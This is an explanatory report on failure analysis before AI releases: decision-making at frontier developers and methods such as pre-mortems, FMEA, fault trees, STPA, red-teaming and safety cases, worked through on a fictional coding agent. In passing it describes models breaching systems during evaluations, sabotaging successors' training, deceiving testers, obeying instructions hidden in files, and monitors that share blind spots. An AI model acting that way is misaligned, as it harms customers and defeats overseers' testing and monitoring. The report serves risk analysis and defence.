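# Failure Analysis and Pre-Mortems Before AI Releases

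## What it means to analyse failure before an AI release

In a failure analysis, an AI developer writes down, before releasing a model, how the release could cause harm and what would prevent it. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have worked this way for decades. AI developers adopted the practice more recently, partly by choice and partly because some laws now require it. People who want to make it compulsory usually assume that decision-makers who have to think about failure will decide differently. That may be true, but it is a claim about behaviour that needs separate evidence.

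A modern AI model is a large file of numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training. The developer can keep the file on its own computers and let people use the model over the internet, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or publish the file for anyone to download. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. Its release decision is whether to make a model available, to the public or inside the company, or to delay, restrict or cancel the release.

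### Who decides, and what they decide

Very few people decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Under this policy, the chief executive, or a person the chief executive names, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and planned safeguards and makes a recommendation, but it has no veto, and leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. The board can reverse a decision, and according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leadership briefs a board committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee can demand further reports, but it probably gets much of its information about a launch from the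 people it oversees.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides the work a little differently. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what development or deployment follows from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' systems already pose, the board and the trust must also approve the assessment.

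These arrangements change often. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the Preparedness Framework was on the way. The same week, Constantin (2026) described a dispute about the staff behind the framework in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remained.

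These people seldom give a plain yes or no. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists gradual release, restricted access and access only through the developer's own servers among the options. OpenAI's advisory group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or different conditions. A model already on sale may also need a new decision. OpenAI treats a later change, such as publishing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), as a new case for review if the earlier analysis no longer fits.

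Using a model inside the company is also a release, though it is easy to overlook. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with safeguards for each. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, yet outsiders know far less about these decisions than about public launches.

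### Harms that a developer cannot take back

The main reason to study failure before an AI release is that withdrawing the model afterwards would not be enough to deal with some harms. Developers of much ordinary software can roughly follow the approach of releasing it, watching what happens and withdrawing it if necessary. OpenAI reserves its closest tracking for AI capabilities whose severe harms would be immediate or have no feasible remedy.

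Copied weights are the clearest case, because once outsiders hold the file, the developer cannot recall it, monitor its use or repair its safeguards. The file can get out through publication or theft, which is why Anthropic treats stolen and modified weights as a threat alongside misuse of its products. According to Ziosi and colleagues, current techniques for removing dangerous knowledge from a model before release suppress it in most situations, but determined users can bring it back through further training or clever prompting.

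A developer can switch off a model that stays on its own servers, but it cannot undo what users did before then, and a gap in the safeguards is open to every user at once. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies. This suggests how many gaps a crowd can find, although the number doesn't measure harm because the attacks were contest entries.

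Agents are models that act through software tools rather than only answering questions. If an agent deletes a database or breaks into a network, shutting it down does not undo the damage. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave as one reason for new safeguards a recent security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which OpenAI's own models had breached during an evaluation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have revealed cases in which their models reached real organisations, also during evaluations. Because these incidents happened during testing, a failure analysis due on the day of the public launch would have come too late for any of them.

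Anthropic also plans for less visible damage. A model used inside an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. Such sabotage is irreversible mainly because nobody notices it in time.

### Capability tests, post-mortems and failure analyses

Much of what developers publish about safety before a release is capability testing, which measures what a model can do. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes the common types. In a relative assessment, evaluators compare the new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe enough. In a bottleneck assessment, they test the model for one skill that experts believe could remove an obstacle keeping attackers from causing serious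 harm, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a simulated version of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and evaluators compare how often each group succeeds. The report doesn't cover how to judge new safeguards, establish whether a model is aligned (whether it pursues the aims its developers intend), or monitor for harm after release.

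A failure analysis uses test results, among other inputs, to work out how a particular release could lead to harm. OpenAI, for example, compiles test results in its Capabilities Report and analyses failure in a separate Safeguards Report. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur in the planned deployment, matches each to the safeguards against it, describes how well those safeguards work and assesses the remaining risk.

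The risk from a release can change even when the model's capabilities don't. Suppose a developer starts to let customers fine-tune a model that has been on sale for six months. Its capability scores are the same as before, but customers may now be able to train away its refusals, so the list of plausible failures has changed. A more capable model can also pose less risk. For example, a model that is much better than its predecessor at finding software flaws might be less risky if the developer offers it only to a small group of trusted defenders.

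Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document for regulators in California and the European Union, treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find better tools and techniques for drawing them out. OpenAI also commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold, which is a small form of failure analysis.

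Failure analysis and capability testing overlap somewhat. Good capability tests begin with threat modelling, in which experts work out how an attack might unfold, and nobody builds a test for a scenario that no one has imagined. For example, Ziosi and colleagues note that evaluators often study short interactions, which can miss some of the most severe harms because they develop gradually over many conversations.

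Capability tests can affect releases without elaborate analysis. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's rules, that finding called for stronger safeguards. Anyone who wants developers to do failure analysis as well therefore has to show what it adds to tests that can already lead to stronger safeguards.

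A post-mortem examines a failure that has already happened. After a safety incident, OpenAI investigates the root cause, scope and impact, and may write a retrospective on the lessons. The investigators know that something went wrong and can trace it backwards. Someone writing before a release must instead choose which few of the many possible failures deserve attention, and may never learn whether they chose well. If a predicted failure doesn't happen, the warning may have prompted a fix, or the danger may have been small all along.

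Real failures do seem to change how companies act. Constantin reported that the new monitoring OpenAI introduced in the summer of 2026 adds about 20% to computing overhead. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early test evidence about Astra as background to its tighter safeguards. Much of the dispute is about whether imagined failures can influence companies to a similar degree.

### Four families of method

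In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and writes down why. The exercise requires little more than a room and an hour or so.

Engineering methods are more systematic. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a table of the ways each part of a system can fail, with the cause, effect, severity, likelihood and detectability of each failure. A fault tree starts from one bad outcome and works back to the combinations of events that could produce it.

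A red-team review is a critique by people assigned to find what is wrong with a system or with the case for releasing it. In AI, the term often means only attacks on the model itself. For example, OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says that more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, tested versions of GPT-4o before its launch in 2024.

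A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Someone who did not write it may add a dissent report, a written critique that the authors must reply to.

### Three effects a requirement might have

A requirement is a rule, set by law, company policy or agreement, that the analysis be done before the release decision. It might lead people to write down more risks. It might change what decision-makers believe, such as how likely a serious incident is. It might also change the release date, the audience, the safeguards, or whether the release happens at all.

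Advocates of these methods tend to conflate finding more ways a release could fail, revising the estimate of its risk, and changing the release decision. A hypothetical case shows why this is a mistake. A team about to release a coding agent has thought of five ways the launch could go wrong. The company requires a pre-mortem, which extends the list to twenty. After reading it, the executive in charge raises the estimated chance of a serious incident in the first year from 2% to 4%, but would delay the launch only if the chance were above 10%. The agent is therefore released on the same day and under the same conditions as it would have been without the pre-mortem.

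The process can fail before that point. Fifteen new entries may be variations on the old five, or things everyone knew but hadn't written down. The people who write the list usually don't make the release decision, and an executive may only skim it. The analysis can even make readers too confident. A document that lists a safeguard beside every known failure is reassuring, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases may create a false sense of safety because they cannot rule out risks that nobody has identified.

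An analysis can also change what a developer believes without changing its decision. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund consider Anthropic's risk reports, which regularly describe the severe risks of its models and why it judges them acceptable. Such a report could conclude that the risk is unacceptably high and still justify deployment. The release would then go ahead even though the analysis itself had been done well.

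To show that a pre-mortem affects decisions, a study would need to do more than find that people list more possible problems. It would need to compare what people chose with what they would have chosen without the exercise.

A short list of weaknesses doesn't show that the analysis had little effect, either. A single new entry can be enough to stop a launch. Engineers who know they will have to describe a weakness may also fix it before the list is written, so a very careful team might produce a list as short as a careless team's.

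A requirement that can change decisions can also distort the analysis it depends on. Williams and Freund recount Anthropic's argument that its own earlier policy had this problem. A finding that a model had crossed a capability threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to make the finding. Anthropic had an interest in this argument, since it was loosening the policy at the time. But the incentive is real, and it would apply to any rule that lets the people doing an analysis decide whether a serious consequence follows.

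Failure analysis can change a release decision without improving it. Delaying a model that would have done no harm deprives users of its benefits in the meantime, and a long analysis of unlikely failures can take skilled people away from work on more likely ones.

The evidence for these effects is uneven. Decision theory can show when learning about a failure ought to change a choice, but not whether executives choose that way. Just-war theory, the branch of ethics about when war is permissible, offers a long-developed argument that leaders must weigh the chance of failure before an act they cannot undo, but it contains no measurements. Experiments are the best way to isolate cause, since researchers can assign the exercise to some people and not to others, though volunteers have far less at stake than a company about to launch a product. Other fields that made failure analysis compulsory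 provide evidence from real organisations under binding rules, but several things usually changed at once. Developers' documents show what a company was willing to write down, but not what it would have done without the analysis. Records of past release decisions can show that a warning existed and that a launch went ahead, but they are a skewed sample because a quietly postponed launch leaves little trace. Models of competition can be used to predict what rivals would do under stated assumptions, and the predictions are only as good as those assumptions.

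## How the main methods work, applied to one release

Suppose a developer plans to sell a coding agent that works directly on its customers' servers. A customer gives the agent a login and a task, such as moving a website to newer software. The agent reads the code, runs commands and installs the changes without stopping for approval at each step. The developer has built two safeguards. A filter blocks destructive commands on any server the customer has labelled "live", meaning that real users depend on it. A monitor, a second AI model, reads the log of the agent's actions and alerts an on-call engineer, who can suspend the session. About 1,000 companies have signed up, and the launch is six weeks away. The company and its numbers are fictional.

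### Pre-mortem

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a meeting in which the leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes, everyone silently writes down every reason they can think of, including ones they would normally think impolitic to mention. Each person then reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and the group keeps going round until all the reasons are recorded. Afterwards, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

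For the coding agent, the leader might announce that it is six months after launch and the company has just withdrawn the product. A support engineer writes that customers gave the agent full administrator logins because the setup guide's example did. A salesperson writes that the biggest customer was a hospital group, which the launch plan treated like any other company. The engineer who built the monitor writes that its alerts went to a phone that nobody answered at night. The project manager then rewrites the guide, adds a night shift and postpones access for hospitals until a later release.

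In an ordinary review the leader asks what might go wrong, and anyone who answers seems to be criticising the plan. In a pre-mortem everyone starts by assuming the plan has failed, so a person can explain why without appearing disloyal. Klein describes a session about software for military air-campaign planners. A team member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

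In that story, people in the room already knew both the problem and the solution. A pre-mortem can bring out what people know, but it can't supply what nobody present knows. If no one on the coding agent's team understands how attackers hide instructions in files, the team probably won't list that failure. The project manager, who may have the most to lose from a delay, also decides what to do with the list. Klein invented the method and mostly supports it with success stories, so the case for it depends more on experiments that compare it with simply asking people to name problems.

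### Failure mode and effects analysis

A team doing an FMEA draws a flowchart of how the product works and then fills in its table of failures step by step. It scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detection (how hard it is to notice in time, with 10 the hardest). The product of the scores is the risk priority number, and the team normally deals with the highest numbers first. Three rows for the coding agent might look like this:

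| Failure | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes a live database | It mistakes a live server for a test server | Customer loses a day's records | 8 | 4 | 3 | 96 |
| Agent obeys instructions that an attacker hid in a file | It cannot reliably tell the customer's instructions from other text | Attacker gets into the server | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
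| Agent leaves temporary files behind | The task has no clean-up step | Disk fills up and the website slows down | 3 | 9 | 8 | 216 |

By these numbers, the team should give leftover files the same priority as a break-in and more than twice the priority of a deleted database. Suppose the team decides it was too lenient and raises the severity of both the break-in and the leftover files by one point. The break-in rises to 10 × 3 × 8 = 240 and the leftover files to 4 × 9 × 8 = 288, so the nuisance now ranks above the break-in.

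This happens because the scores are ordinal, meaning they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) argues that multiplying such scores is therefore mathematically invalid. The hospital teams in the study used a probability scale on which 5 meant one occurrence every six months and 9 meant one every three or four days. The frequencies differ roughly fiftyfold, but multiplication treats the difference as less than twofold. Multiplying three scores from 1 to 10 also gives only 120 possible results, so very different failures often tie.

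Two teams may not even produce the same rows. In 2009 Shebl and colleagues recruited one team from each of two large teaching hospitals in the same English health service trust. Both teams analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. According to Westgard's summary in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (2012), each team found about 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The risk priority numbers added up to 1,165 for one team and 4,518 for the other, and the teams did not agree on the five most important failures. They made 26 and 39 recommendations, of which only nine were the same, so a manager's spending would have depended heavily on which team did the analysis.

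Both teams also overlooked a common failure, the missed dose. Shebl and colleagues compared the lists with three years of the trust's incident reports and found 22 relevant incidents. Nine were of types that the teams had not listed, and in seven of those nine a patient had missed a dose. The sample is small, and staff don't report every incident. Still, these teams knew their hospitals well. A team releasing a new AI agent has less experience to draw on, so its list is unlikely to be more complete.

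The flowchart was more reliable than the scores. Both teams' maps matched the main steps that a researcher saw on the wards. For the coding agent, drawing every step between a customer's request and a changed server would force someone to ask where the "live" labels come from. The fault tree below shows why the answer matters so much. But the work takes time. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports that staff in a six-month hospital trial proposed 19 topics and completed eight analyses. They dropped seven of the others because participants lacked time.

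Recent adaptations to AI keep the table but rely less on the arithmetic. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists failure modes with their causes, warning signs and controls. Its row on unsafe actions fits the coding agent well. The causes include excess permissions, a mistaken target and no way to reverse a change. A warning sign might be an attempted deletion or an action outside the task. The controls include giving the agent only the access it needs and checking each action with a separate program that the agent cannot switch off.

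For some AI failures, the detection score would be close to guesswork. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that learns during training to deceive its human reviewers. It rates the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as low but above zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low. Developers cannot easily check the last two ratings by testing, because a model that deceives its testers would also distort the results.

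### Fault tree

The fault tree starts from a top event, here the deletion of a given customer's live database within a year. For this to happen, the agent must issue the dangerous command, the filter must miss it, and the monitor must fail to get the session suspended in time. Engineers join conditions that must all hold, such as these three, with an AND gate. They use an OR gate for alternative causes, such as the agent issuing the command by mistake or because an attacker has tricked it.

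Suppose the yearly chance of a dangerous command is 8% from a mistake and 2% from an attack. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.92 × 0.98), or 9.84%. In tests, the filter misses 5% of such commands and the monitor fails on 10%. If the safeguards also fail independently, the chance of the top event is:

0.0984 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.000492

That is about a one in 2,000 chance per customer per year. With 1,000 customers, the developer should expect one deleted database about every two years.

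But both safeguards rely on the customer's labels. If a customer has labelled a live server as a test server, the filter lets the deletion through, and the monitor treats it as cleanup of a test machine. If wrong labels cause most of the filter's misses, the monitor might also fail in, say, 80% of the cases where the filter does. The two would then fail together 4% of the time (0.05 × 0.80) instead of 0.5%. The chance of the top event would rise to 0.0984 × 0.04, or about one in 250, and the developer could expect about four deleted databases a year.

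Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this, because the filter still misses 5% of dangerous commands and the monitor fails on 10%. From those two rates alone, the team can conclude only that the safeguards fail together between 0% and 5% of the time. At the upper end, the risk is ten times the 0.5% that the team got by assuming independence.

The tree can still help the team find such a problem. Touzet and colleagues recommend looking for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that can cause the top event. In the first drawing of the tree, every cut set contains three events: a dangerous command, a filter miss and a monitor miss. Once the team adds wrong labels to the tree, the top event can result from just a mistaken deletion and one wrong label. Checking the labels would therefore be a better use of the remaining six weeks than making the filter slightly more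 accurate.

Shared weaknesses are probably common in AI systems. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that used the same underlying model often failed together, and they warn against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence that the components fail independently. A monitor from the same model family as the coding agent could have the same blind spots. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) draws on public accounts of how AI companies use coding agents internally to describe how safeguards could also weaken together over time. The same internal policies set an agent's permissions, the rules for human review and the alert thresholds, and staff who want to work faster and see fewer false alarms may gradually relax all of these together. The paper has no operational data showing that this is happening,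 but it is plausible.

Statistical tools can represent dependence between events. In a Bayesian network, for example, the team draws which events influence which others and assigns probabilities to each combination. The team still needs evidence about how often the safeguards fail together, which it may not have before launch. Attackers also learn from failed attempts. Touzet and colleagues point out that a model that treats each attack as independent will therefore underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds. A fault tree contains only the branches someone thought to draw, and experiments suggest that people often fail to notice missing branches.

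### System-theoretic process analysis

Engineers in aviation and autonomous vehicles use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for accidents that can arise from poor control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a loss can occur even when every component operates properly.

The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards (dangerous states of the system) that could lead to them. One loss is the destruction of a customer's data, and one hazard is an agent that keeps changing live servers outside its assigned task. The team then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller gets back. The on-call engineer controls the agent by suspending sessions and learns about its behaviour from the monitor. The agent controls the servers by running commands.

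Next, the team examines each control action with a checklist. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses one that covers actions that are absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or stopped too early. Applied to suspending a session, it suggests that the engineer might never suspend it, suspend the wrong one, or let the agent resume before anyone understands the problem. The "mistimed" item leads to this unsafe control action: *the engineer suspends the session after the agent has already deleted the live database.*

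Finally, the team works out how that could happen. Perhaps the monitor reads the log in ten-minute batches, and the engineer needs a manager's approval before interrupting a paying customer. The deletion takes only a few seconds, so the data is gone even if the monitor detects the problem and the engineer and manager both follow the procedure. Tests of the model or of the monitor's accuracy would not reveal the delay. The team could respond by holding every deletion until the monitor has checked it, or by letting the engineer act without approval.

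Carlucci and colleagues derived almost the same unsafe control action for a coding agent inside an AI company, a shutdown command that comes too late, after the agent has done harm. They traced it to slow procedures and delayed information. They had set aside FMEA and fault trees because those methods focus on failures of individual parts, and a gradual loss of control may have no clear triggering event. A careful analyst could also have found the delay with the fault tree above, which includes a monitor that fails to get the session suspended in time, but STPA requires the analyst to ask about timing for every control action.

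Some requirements from STPA can become rules that software enforces. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe a calendar agent that moves a meeting because of the user's medical appointment and reveals the reason in an email to colleagues. They start with what each affected person values, identify what that person could lose, and work out which behaviour would cause the loss. They then write a rule that every email must leave out information private to the user. A separate program checks the rule before the email goes out, so safety does not depend on the agent's judgement. A checking program run on a formal model of such a system found leaks only when the rules were absent. The guarantee holds only if private information is labelled correctly, and a similar rule for the coding agent would depend on correct server labels.

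A team using STPA still needs another way to decide which problems to fix first. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank the hazards they found because they lacked data on frequency and consequences. They also expect different analysts to draw the system differently and find different hazards, so the inconsistency in the hospital FMEAs may well recur here. Language models can speed up the search for scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues used one to generate candidates, but they warn that it may skew which scenarios people consider.

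### Red-team review of the model and of the argument

In a red-team review of the model, people try to make the coding agent do harm. They might hide instructions in its files, give it an ambiguous task near a live database, or pose as a customer who wants help breaking into someone else's system. They report which attacks worked and perhaps estimate how often. If they find nothing, the agent may be robust, or they may have had too little time or skill. Real attackers can keep trying after launch and may need to succeed only once.

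Reviewers can also challenge the argument for release, often without using the model. They read the launch document and look for conclusions that could be wrong even if the test results are accurate. For example, they might notice that the filter's 5% miss rate came from test servers that all had correct labels, that the team tested an earlier version of the agent, or that large customers can turn the filter off.

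A company that does only the model review can therefore miss a weak argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) includes a report by outside red-teamers among the evidence for a safety case, and separately calls for an independent third party to review the whole case. OpenAI's dissent report puts this sort of review in writing. But reviewers of an argument see mainly what the company chose to write down, and may lack the access to check it.

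### Safety case

A safety case can draw on the results of all the other methods. Buhl and colleagues divide it into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. For the coding agent, a small part of it might read as follows:

- **Scope:** The case covers business customers who keep the filter switched on.
- **Objective:** In any year, a given customer has less than a one in 1,000 chance that the agent deletes its live database.
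- **Argument:** A deletion requires a dangerous command that gets past both the filter and the monitor. Such commands are rare, each safeguard usually works, and the two fail independently. The risk is therefore about one in 2,000.
- **Evidence:** The team attaches test results for the agent, the filter and the monitor, along with the red-team report.

Writing the argument out makes it easier to see that the team has test results for every step except the claim that the safeguards fail independently. If that claim is false in the way described above, the risk is about one in 250, four times the limit. The team should have to close this gap, because a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until they show otherwise.

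Objectives can be far stricter. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year that the system causes an event that kills 1,000 or more people. A developer could not confirm that the risk is below this threshold just by running the system and counting such events, so the safety case would rest largely on the reasoning that connects test results to the objective.

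*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI developers and the researchers they draw on have adopted the term "safety case" but too little of the practice behind it. In other safety-critical industries, engineers start the case when they begin designing a system and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. Work on AI has concentrated on showing that a finished model is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout their design, not simply because they didn't crash in tests. A case of this kind for the coding agent would begin with design decisions, such as whether to train the agent to ask before deleting anything. After launch, the developer would revise the case whenever customers started using the agent in a new way.

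They also find weaknesses in the arguments themselves. One published framework for AI safety cases supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence but no argument that the evidence is sufficient. For the coding agent, the same mistake would be to write "the agent does not delete live databases" and attach a report of 500 test runs without a deletion. Even if the tests were perfectly realistic, 500 clean runs would be compatible with a true rate of about one deletion in 170 runs, at the usual 95% confidence level. The safety case would also need an argument that the tests resemble real use.

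The danger is what safety engineers call paper safety, where writing the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. The safety case for Britain's Nimrod military aircraft is a notorious example. Feakins and colleagues say that the AI researchers do not intend this and that their testing is often rigorous. But researchers often justify AI safety cases by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation, and they lose much of that justification if AI developers leave out the practices those industries use.

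This criticism is persuasive about timing. If the team starts its case six weeks before launch, it can still add a filter or delay the release in response, but it probably can't train the model differently. It is less clear how much a case for an AI model would gain from evidence gathered during development. An aircraft engineer can often calculate how a design choice affects the strength of a wing, but AI developers have only a limited ability to trace a model's behaviour back to a training decision. Feakins and colleagues offer a worked example with two dangers, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, but it is an illustration they assembled from published research, not a case for a real release.

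Starting earlier would not remove the bias towards finding that the system is safe. Touzet and colleagues point out that people writing a safety case look for enough evidence to support their claim, and need not map every way the system could cause harm. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that this encourages confirmation bias and that the writers should try to show that the system is unsafe. Buhl and colleagues found little direct evidence on whether safety cases work, although they report that most practitioners consider the method effective.

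### What each method finds and misses

Using more than one method usually turns up more failures. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, held two workshops on a service for patients who take blood-thinning drugs. One group used a healthcare version of FMEA for six hours and found 72 risks. The other used a structured set of "what if" questions for two hours and found 61. Fewer than half of the risks on either list were also on the other, and neither list overlapped much with risks that staff had found earlier by investigating incidents. The workshops had different participants, five in each, so the differences in results could come from the methods or from the people. Either way, a release team has reason not to rely on a single session. The table compares the methods as they apply to the coding agent.

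| Method | What it is good at finding | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-mortem | Worries that team members have kept to themselves, such as unanswered night alerts | Failures that nobody in the room knows about; which failures matter most |
| FMEA | Failures of individual steps, with their causes and possible controls | Interactions between steps; reliable priorities, if the team multiplies scores |
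| Fault tree | Combinations of failures that lead to one chosen outcome | Other outcomes, missing branches and, unless the team looks for them, shared causes such as wrong labels |
| STPA | Delays and poor coordination when every part works as designed | How likely each problem is |
| Red-team review of the model | Specific inputs and situations that make the agent do harm | Attacks beyond the testers' time or skill; mistakes in the case for release |
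| Red-team review of the argument | Unsupported assumptions, such as independent safeguards | Facts that the authors left out and reviewers cannot check |
| Safety case | Gaps between the evidence and the claim that the release is safe | Dangers outside its claims; evidence that its authors had no reason to seek |

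## Decision theory: when thinking about failure should change a choice

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, provides a way to measure how much a failure analysis improves a release decision. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. This sum is called expected utility when the values measure how much the chooser cares about each outcome.

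### A release decision in numbers

A developer has a model ready to launch. Counting everyone affected, releasing it is worth +10 if the model is sound and −100 if it has a serious flaw. Holding it back is worth 0. The developer puts the chance of a flaw at 5%, so the expected value of releasing blind is:

(0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 100) = 4.5

That beats 0, so the developer should release. But it could first run a failure analysis that raises an alarm for 60% of flawed models and, mistakenly, for 10% of sound ones. Alarms then occur 12.5% of the time: 3% from flawed models (0.05 × 0.60) and 9.5% from sound ones (0.95 × 0.10). Even after an alarm the model is probably fine, since the chance of a flaw is 0.03 ÷ 0.125, or 24%. But releasing it is now a bad bet:

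(0.76 × 10) − (0.24 × 100) = −16.4

The developer should therefore hold after an alarm. If there is no alarm, the chance of a flaw falls to about 2.3% and releasing is worth about 7.5. The table breaks down the expected value by the analysis's finding, and each entry is already weighted by the probability of that finding.

| Choice | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | −2.05 | 6.55 | 4.50 |
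| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice for each finding | 0 | 6.55 | 6.55 |

The analysis raises the expected value from 4.5 to 6.55. This gain of 2.05 is the value of information, and all of it comes from the alarm column, where the developer replaces a loss of 2.05 with 0. A developer that would release despite an alarm gains nothing from the analysis, even if the alarm raises its estimate of the danger from 5% to 24%, because its expected value is still −2.05 + 6.55 = 4.5.

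Releasing is better than holding as long as the chance of a flaw is below one in 11, or about 9%. An analysis is useful only if one of its possible findings would move the estimate across that threshold. A more nervous review team might still catch 60% of flawed models but also object to a third of the sound ones. Because so many of its objections would be to sound models, the chance of a flaw after an objection would be only about 8.7%, and the developer should release anyway.

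The gain from the analysis also has to exceed the losses it causes. Here the gain is 2.05, about a fifth of the benefit of a sound release, so a delay that deprived users of more than that would cancel it.

In a real case nobody could measure the 5% in advance. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), on assessing risks to the public, argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options. The conclusion here doesn't depend much on the exact figure, because with the same payoffs and analysis, the developer should release after a clean report and hold after an alarm for any starting estimate between about 1.6% and 18%.

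### Good's theorem and its assumptions

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal decision-maker never lowers her expected utility by gathering free information before she chooses. He was trying to explain why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Others had found versions of the argument earlier, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note and Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

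The proof works like the table above. Let g(j, k) be the entry for act j and finding k. Someone who chooses after seeing the finding takes the largest entry in each column and adds these up. Someone who chooses beforehand adds up each row and takes the largest total. The first method can never give less:

Σₖ maxⱼ g(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(j, k)

This holds because a person who waits for the finding can still pick the row with the largest total in every column, and she can switch wherever another entry is larger. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this to a government that picks the best tax regime for each state separately, which must do at least as well as it would with one regime for the whole country. If the same act is best whatever the finding, the two sides are equal and the information is worth nothing.

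In a pre-mortem the team gathers no new data and only thinks. Skyrms shows in *The Value of Knowledge* that the result still holds when thinking alone changes someone's mind, as long as the thinker regards the change as learning. Roughly, this means she must be willing now to trust whatever probability she ends up with. She therefore can't expect the exercise to raise or lower her estimate on average. In the release example the estimate rises to 24% an eighth of the time and otherwise falls to about 2.3%, so the average is still 5%. An executive who is sure that a pre-mortem will leave her more worried should either be more worried already or suspect that the exercise distorts her judgement. That suspicion has some basis, because a pre-mortem asks people to imagine only failure.

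Good's theorem also requires that observing something does not change it. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. Failure analysis often breaks this condition in a helpful way, because engineers who find a flaw can fix it. If an alarm led to repairs and a later release worth 8, instead of a cancelled release worth 0, the expected value in the example would rise from 6.55 to 7.55.

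The third requirement is that the decision-maker will respond correctly to what she learns and knows that she will, which may not be true of executives. Suppose the developer could also choose a wider release, worth +12 if the model is sound and −300 if it is flawed. Even after a clean report, this is worse than the ordinary release by about 4.9 to 7.5. But an executive who reads "no alarm" as "no flaw" will choose it, because releasing a sound model widely is worth 12 rather than 10. If she holds the model back after an alarm and releases it widely otherwise, her expected value is 4.26, less than the 4.5 she would have had without the analysis. The false sense of safety that Ziosi and colleagues warn about could make a release more dangerous in this way.

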